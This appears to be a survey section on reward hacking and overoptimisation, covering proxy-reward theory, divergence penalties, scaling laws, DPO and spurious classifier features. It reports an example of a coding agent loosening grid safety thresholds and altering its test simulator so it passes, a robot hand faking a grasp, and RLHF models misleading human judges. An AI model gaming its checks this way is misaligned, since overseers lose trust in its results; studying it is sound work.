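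On a flat map where the proxy points due east and the true reward points 60 degrees north of east, moving one unit east gains 1 in proxy reward and 0.5 in true reward. If the policy then meets a wall running from north-west to south-east, it can still raise the proxy by sliding south-east, but each unit of movement now gains 0.71 in proxy reward and loses 0.26 in true reward. No direction available at the wall raises both. The rewards and the environment have not changed; the true reward falls only because the policy changed direction.

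A harmful turn is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is smaller, and more likely with more optimisation, because the path meets more faces and each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in simulated grids, grids with a cliff, random networks of states and branching trees. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and blended them in different proportions to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. This shows that the pattern can arise in very simple environments with no deliberately added loophole. It does not estimate how often real proxies fail, because nobody chose these proxies for their usefulness and a drop of any size counted.

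The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

On the map, the proxy's length is 1 and θ is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 0.87. Moving east raises the proxy reward by 1 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training may continue. Moving along the wall raises it by only 0.71 per unit, so training stops on reaching the wall, where the true reward peaks.

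In the simulations the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because the designer knows the size of the angle but not its direction. On the map, if the true reward had pointed 60 degrees *south* of east, sliding along the wall would have gained 0.97 per unit, but the rule would still have stopped. If the true angle is larger than the designer believed, the rule can fail to prevent a fall.

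### Guarantees from staying near ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a definition closer to how people pick proxies. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy can be very wrong about states and actions the base policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

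This is a weaker requirement than unhackability, because a proxy may misrank many policies as long as the optimised policy is better than the starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove that its corrected proxies are not hackable.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

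Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The term χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the occupancy measures of the two policies. It is 1 less than the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, where each state and action is weighted by how often the new policy visits it. A policy that keeps to half of the base policy's behaviour and does it twice as often has a divergence of 1. One that keeps to a fifth and does it five times as often has a divergence of 4.

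Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. At a divergence of 1, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 2.8. With a better proxy, where r is 0.9, it reaches zero at about 5.3.

The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for chi-squared divergence, rather than the KL penalty that developers usually apply to language models.

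Chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that used to be rare far more heavily than KL divergence does. In the previous section's heavy-tailed example, the probability of some answers rose from one in a billion to one in a hundred. That change has a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

The other difference is that the penalty applies to occupancy, meaning the situations an agent ends up in as well as the choices it makes there. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but over time it leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on actions alone fail to guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

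They tested these penalties in several settings. The traffic proxy was average speed, as in the slip-road example. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the glucose proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. For language models, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better:

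| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

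Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet optimising it without a penalty always produced a policy worse than the base policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in every setting. It achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only about 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation. Keeping a policy close to ordinary behaviour rules out much better strategies that look very different. The last language-model cell in the table is empty because the stand-in for the true reward could itself be hacked with enough optimisation.

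The table flatters the method somewhat. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that gave the best *true* reward, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward cannot choose it that way. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise this objection and try to do without the hidden reward. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy, find the one under which the current policy does worst, and train the policy to do well against it. Their guarantee is

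true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where g is the proxy gain in standard deviations. With r at 0.8 and g at 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.8 at a divergence of 1, instead of the earlier 0.5. At a divergence of 4 it gives −0.24, so there is still no guarantee. The sharper analysis helps a policy that has moved efficiently towards higher proxy reward, but it cannot rescue one that has moved too far.

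In their tests, Liu and colleagues got better worst-case results than the earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward. They also found that the earlier method's training procedure updated the neural network it uses to estimate divergence too little. As a result, policies still reached situations that the base policy never visited, where the true reward could be anything. Training the network for longer reduced the problem.

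Their approach still depends on r, the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They chose the values of r that gave the best worst-case return, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Choosing r this way avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't establish that the true reward has that correlation with the proxy.

### Does a fixed objective end in catastrophe?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. They argue that a sufficiently capable, unconstrained agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a consequentialist objective that a designer fixed in advance.

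Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A designer could rule out this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

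Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average result that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average result from choosing an objective without any such information, for example the output of an untrained reward model, and having an agent that knows the environment thoroughly maximise it. They expect this to be much worse, because a competent agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective.

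Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines, so the term covers a wide range of outcomes. A designer could set the threshold as high as the contemporary value, and then any performance worse than an ineffective robot's would count as catastrophic.

The theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

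information ≥ (1/p) · D.

Here p is the *attainability* of outcomes. Each outcome has a probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with probability slightly above the primordial value. D is large when arbitrary optimisation almost never gives a good result.

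The division by p arises because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, any single safe outcome at the top of the proxy's ranking will almost certainly be unavailable. The proxy has to rank something like a million safe outcomes near the top for the highest-ranked outcome the agent can reach to be likely to be safe.

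Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the second coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer can easily supply. If the second coin instead lands heads once in 10^100 tosses, the bound is still about 20 megabytes, because D grows only logarithmically as heads becomes rarer.

Marklund and colleagues arrive at prohibitive amounts of information by supposing that one outcome for the coding agent, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. If many records are equally safe, the designer doesn't need to specify the details that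 distinguish them. The argument therefore works only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or attainability is far below one in a million.

A critic would also contest the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one, whereas people train reward models because judgements about some outcomes carry over to others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The information requirement then depends on how attainable whole groups are. They argue that this requirement could still be huge, since similar outcomes may be possible or impossible together. In this version, learning about one group still gives no information about another.

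Another condition is that the true reward is independent of which outcomes turn out to be attainable. This is doubtful where people have arranged their surroundings to make good outcomes easier to reach.

The theorem also requires an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which does not explicitly optimise an objective while it is in use. They suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, so that the designer can respond to problems and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that change this way. The abstract's statement that the results apply to any objective from "modern industrial AI development pipelines" is too broad, because such an objective fits the model only if the other conditions also hold.

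Limited capability is safe in this model because causing great harm takes skill. An agent that changed the grid's code at random would struggle to get any change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. Limited capability can also be useful, a result Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*. They start from the policies that look best without any information and penalise the agent's KL divergence from an even mixture of them. If some of those policies are in fact better than others, a proxy containing even a tiny amount of information can beat the contemporary value at some level of optimisation pressure. Mild pressure favours the better policies, while the penalty keeps the agent away from extreme strategies. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but gives no way to find them without knowing the true reward.

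## Experiments that optimise against a learned reward model

The theorems don't establish how often training makes the harmful changes they allow. To find out, researchers could train a language model against a reward model, pausing at many points to ask people whether the answers are getting better or worse. That is expensive, because the differences are often small and each measurement takes many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, avoided the cost in 2022 by using a second model in place of the people. Many later experiments copy this design.

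### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had earlier trained on human comparisons, as their *gold model*. They treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true target. For 100,000 pairs of answers, they recorded which answer had the higher gold reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy. They used the gold reward only to measure the results of this optimisation.

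They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself doesn't change, but the kept answers follow a different distribution from single answers. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the model.

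Both ways, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. Simple formulas describe the gold reward if d stands for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold reward climbs and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it back. Both can vary with the proxy. This is the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration:

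| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. It disappears at twice that distance, or about 200 billion answers, far more than anyone would sample for one question. The curve is very flat near the peak, so going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 takes about 43 times as much sampling but loses only 7 per cent of the gain. With a worse proxy, where β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about six answers and is gone by about 150.

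The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve cannot be accurate close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao et al. (2022) chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, which many formulas can achieve. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is awkward because that is the score developers can see.

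If the proxy's error were independent normal noise, the gold reward would keep rising, as in the earlier normal example. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal Goodhart effect, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They associate this effect with β and the milder regressional effect with α. This is an interpretation of the formula, because the experiment does not separate the two effects.

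### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted every proxy size while β fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies differed from smaller ones mainly in how long they remained useful under optimisation.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

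Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not overoptimise more, though it might have been expected to find the proxy's faults sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies. The experiment compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

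Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, whose protection can in theory fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so it worked like stopping training early. It also raised the *proxy* score at a given distance, which made it look more useful than it was. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

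A KL divergence that is safe for one optimisation method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. When gold reward was plotted against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. If α and β stay constant and the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning implies a gain of β · d · ln k over a single round. Three rounds would add 1.1βd, and three more would add only another 0.7βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off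 after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable method, though it limited flexibility.

### Training on preferences directly

Some methods do not use a separate reward model. The best known is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses human comparisons between pairs of answers to train the language model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The change in an answer's log probability from the starting model acts as an implicit reward. Removing the separate reward model does not guarantee that DPO avoids overoptimization.

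Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how strongly training held the model near its starting point. GPT-4 then judged how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the starting point grew, this win rate rose and then fell. When the restraint was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. *RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for its method on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters when the training comparisons were filtered too aggressively.

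Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. So win rates also rise and then fall under direct training, but these data don't show which of the two curves is right.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. This result is hard to compare with the earlier one on policy size because in direct training one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so making it larger improves both.

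Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons leaving much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. Two people compare A with B and disagree, and nobody looks at C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, DPO only requires that the trained model also give them equal probability. A model that gives each of them 50 per cent meets this requirement, and so does one that gives each of them 1 per cent and C 98 per cent. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the compared sequences became less likely.

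The usual training statistics were of little use for predicting overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the win rate. Correcting for the tendency to write longer summaries changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent overoptimization.

### How much data an optimisation budget needs

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons help, but they found no neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If K is the KL divergence that a developer allows and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

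√( min(K, ln M) ).

The rule comes from a simple model of selection. Imagine a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of answers without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up, and a policy then has to choose a relevant answer. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over a choice made without any comparisons is at most

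σ · √( 2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) ).

Each term in the minimum limits the search separately. The best of N normal draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. With a KL divergence of K, a policy can pick the best of roughly e^K draws, which gives a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. The other limit comes from the M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward. The policy is therefore choosing the best of about 2pM draws, however far it moves.

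Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers gives their full ranking. A policy that then chooses the highest-ranked relevant answer achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when K and the data are large. The same form of rule holds for noisy comparisons, but it requires more of them.

The useful KL budget is therefore about ln(pM), so doubling it requires roughly squaring the data. Ignoring p, 1,000 comparisons support a budget of 6.9, and a million support 13.8. Because the gain grows with the square root of the budget, this thousandfold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only 41 per cent.

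This theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, any policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so raising one raises the other, and an excessive budget adds nothing but does no harm. The decline seen in experiments must come from trained reward models that are worse than this best estimate.

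Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold reward that any number of candidates produced. These are the fits for the smallest proxy with noiseless comparisons, where 1 would be perfect:

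| Peak gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The two logarithmic forms are hard to tell apart, because ln M only doubles between M = 600 and M = 300,000, and over so short a range a quantity and its square root have nearly the same shape, though statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies. Under either form, returns to data diminish slowly.

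The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, and when they reweighted all the answers by proxy score instead of picking one. It held even though the gold rewards for individual prompts were not quite normally distributed.

The experiment measured the height of the peak, so it supports the rule for setting K only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets were also more varied. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

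### What a gold model cannot show

A fall in gold reward shows that the answers got worse by the gold model's standard. Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out a further gap between the labels people give and what people want, which they call their main limitation. As an example of this gap, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

One example shows how far the gold model's scores can be from human judgement. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one the proxy scored highest was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in, and had a gold reward of 0.55. The pothole therefore has the highest gold reward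 of the three, although most people would prefer the sponge.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the gold model agreed with human preferences on 75.2 per cent of held-out comparisons. People also disagree with each other, so not all of the remaining 24.8 per cent is error. But such figures are measured on ordinary answers, and the experiments then use the gold model to score heavily optimised ones, for which nobody has checked its agreement with people. If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, such as scoring confident prose too highly, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores, and the result will look like an improvement.

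Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) met this difficulty in creative writing. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It picked the story with more votes in 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They used it to train two types of smaller judge, one that gives only a verdict and one that writes out its reasoning first. They then trained story-writing models on the judges' verdicts.

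The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but writers trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training with a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy also produced a better writer than training with a later version with 82.3 per cent. Accuracy on a fixed set therefore did not predict how useful a judge would be for training. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be responsible for the difference between them.

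In these experiments, policy size seemed to matter. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found no such difference, but they measured the peak by KL divergence rather than training steps, so the two results may not conflict.

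Human readers might not confirm these results, because the gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family and may share the preferences of the judges that did better. Raychev and colleagues checked with a different, larger judge, which preferred the stories from verdict-only training in only 42 of 80 cases. For one pairing, the gap in gold ratings implied that those stories would win more than two-thirds of the time, but they won 17 of 40. At the peak gold rating, 94 per cent of the stories from verdict-only training in that pairing opened with the same line. A person reading a few of them would notice the repetition, which a judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect.

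### People and checkable answers

A few experiments have used people, rather than a gold reward model, to judge the results of optimisation. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), six people made 7,650 comparisons of images without knowing how each image had been generated. Optimising images against two generic reward models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, made them look worse to these people, whereas optimising against a model of each person's own taste made them look better. The panel was small, and its members' ratings had also helped to train the personal model. Still, the result shows that optimising against a generic reward model can reduce quality as people judge it.

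*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) proposes a way to forecast how human-rated quality will change within a limited range of optimisation pressure, before any optimisation is done. The method uses at least two human ratings of each item, for instance each of 300 existing answers, to estimate how quality will initially respond to selection on the proxy and how that response will change as selection gets stronger. The average correlation between proxy and ratings would not be enough for this forecast.

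Human approval can itself diverge from the target. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages, where they could check correctness. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the experiment, while correctness barely improved. People also became more likely to accept wrong answers. When the reward model was trained on public chatbot votes, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.

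In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims, though they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The programming experiment is also weaker evidence about reward models because it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for human checking that Wen and colleagues designed by hand. Until someone repeats the study with working code, it is weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

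Researchers can study overoptimization without human judgement by using problems whose answers can be checked. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) took 10,000 language-model answers to each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. They scored the answers with six highly ranked reward models, selected the highest-scoring answer among n, and checked whether it was correct. In some combinations of problem set, language model and reward model, accuracy rose with n and then fell, which shows that overoptimization can occur without a gold model.

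Yano and colleagues explain the turn by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers usually had the higher average score, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out. With few candidates the averages matter most, and a correct answer tends to win. With many, the winner comes from the extremes, where the more spread-out group dominates. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

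n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer starts to fall at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, accuracy starts to fall at about seven. The reward model fails under strong selection even though both score distributions have light tails, because its errors depend on whether the answer is correct.

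Checks can also be wrong, and selecting from many attempts makes this worse. Suppose an automatic checker passes every correct solution and 1 per cent of incorrect ones. If a language model solves a problem half the time, about 1 per cent of the solutions that pass are wrong. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 91 per cent of those that pass are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked solutions to mathematics problems that had passed an automatic check. The more attempts a model had needed before one passed, the more often the passing solution was wrong. Language models acting as judges underestimated how often passing solutions were wrong.

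## Classifiers whose features stopped predicting the label

A *classifier* sorts inputs into categories, or *labels*, such as "cow" and "camel". Once trained, it labels whatever inputs it is given, whereas the policies in the last section searched for inputs that scored well. So when a classifier does worse in a new place, the likely cause is the changed environment rather than extra optimisation pressure.

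The proxies in these classifiers are *spurious features*, which predict the right label in the training data but not when conditions change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows in pasture and camels in desert sand, which could label any animal on green grass a cow.

### Why some correlations outlast a change of environment

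A feature can predict a label for several reasons, and different changes upset each of them. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, illustrate the links with online reviews. The table adds a medical example:

| Link between feature and label | Example | What upsets it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature causes the label | Detailed reviews get more "helpful" votes | Readers change their idea of what is helpful |
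| The label causes the feature | A disease leaves a shadow on an X-ray | The disease looks different, or becomes rarer |
| Both share a common cause | Books get warmer reviews than clothing and also more "helpful" votes | The mix of products changes |
| Selection ties them together | A dataset includes only films with 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many | The classifier meets films with fewer reviews |

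Veitch and colleagues hold the causal links fixed and let confounding and selection vary. For example, a reviewer's opinion shapes the review in any shop, but the share of books among the products differs between shops.

Even when the label causes the feature, the feature can mislead if the label becomes rarer. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90 per cent of people with a disease and 10 per cent of people without it. If half the patients have the disease, a patient with a shadow has a 90 per cent chance of having it. If only one patient in 100 has the disease, that chance falls to about 8 per cent, even though the disease produces shadows as often as before. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this *prevalence shift*. When the feature causes the label, the main danger is *annotation shift*, in which the people who assign labels change their definitions.

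Selecting cases for a dataset can create a correlation that is absent from the full population. Suppose half of 1,000 horror films and half of 1,000 romantic comedies are good, so genre doesn't predict quality. A dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. All the comedies qualify, but only 450 good horror films and 50 bad ones do. In the dataset, 90 per cent of horror films are good, compared with 50 per cent of comedies, so a classifier trained on it learns to treat the word "horror" as a sign of quality.

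Often nobody knows the causal structure well enough to fill in such a table. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a workaround that counts a correlation as causal if it holds in both training and use, and as spurious otherwise. This is practical, but it sorts correlations only by the changes observed so far, so a correlation that has held in every hospital may still fail in the next one.

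### Birds classified by background

A standard benchmark called Waterbirds asks a classifier to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the background usually matches the bird. Suppose they match in 950 of 1,000 training photographs. Here are three possible classifiers, with accuracy in per cent:

| Classifier uses | Bird and background match | They disagree | Average in training conditions | Average where half match |
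|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Background only | 100 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| Both | 99 | 57 | 97 | 78 |

The classifier that uses both shape and background has the highest average accuracy in training conditions, and the shape-only classifier has the lowest, although it is the best one elsewhere. The 50 mismatched photographs distinguish reliance on shape from reliance on background, but they are too few to change the average much. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

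The 57 per cent in the table is realistic. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3 per cent on Waterbirds after standard training. Kumar then tried to find the mismatched photographs without background labels. By the end of training, the network has fitted nearly all the photographs, so its errors no longer identify the mismatched ones. But it classifies the matching photographs by a shared rule and fits the mismatched ones individually, which makes those fits fragile. Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to every image and gave more weight in training to those whose predictions changed. This raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when the true groups were known.

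### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, which scanners they use, and what marks they leave on images, so image features that identify the hospital can also predict disease. In the best-known early case, a 2018 study of pneumonia detection by Zech and colleagues, neural networks relied on such features and did worse at other hospitals.

A hypothetical example shows how useful the shortcut can look. Hospital A contributes 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000, 20 of them from patients with pneumonia. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every image from A a higher score than every image from B. It ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it about 76 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, or at a third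 one, it does no better than chance.

More careful fitting would not remove this problem. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that even a model with no error on its training data would reflect the bias in that data, because using the extra information improves its performance there. The paper distinguishes three sources of such bias between groups of patients: differences in how common a disease is, how it looks on a scan, and how doctors label it.

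### When accuracy in training conditions predicts accuracy elsewhere

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that a model's accuracy in training conditions is often an excellent guide to its accuracy elsewhere, contrary to what the birds example suggests. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each in its training conditions and in changed ones, such as photographs from a different source or satellite images from later years. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models fell close to a straight line. For nine of ten pairs of datasets, the line explained at least 94 per cent of the variation. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line but not off it.

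The line is straight only when accuracy is plotted on a stretched scale, as standard deviations on a bell curve, where 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. Suppose the changed conditions lower every model's score by 0.8 on this scale. A model with 84 per cent accuracy in training conditions then gets 58 per cent in the new ones, and a model with 98 per cent gets 88 per cent. Every model does worse, but their ranking stays the same. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line, which offers a way to estimate accuracy without labels.

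*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed for new environments on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned standard training did as well as any of them. Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious features were rare in practice.

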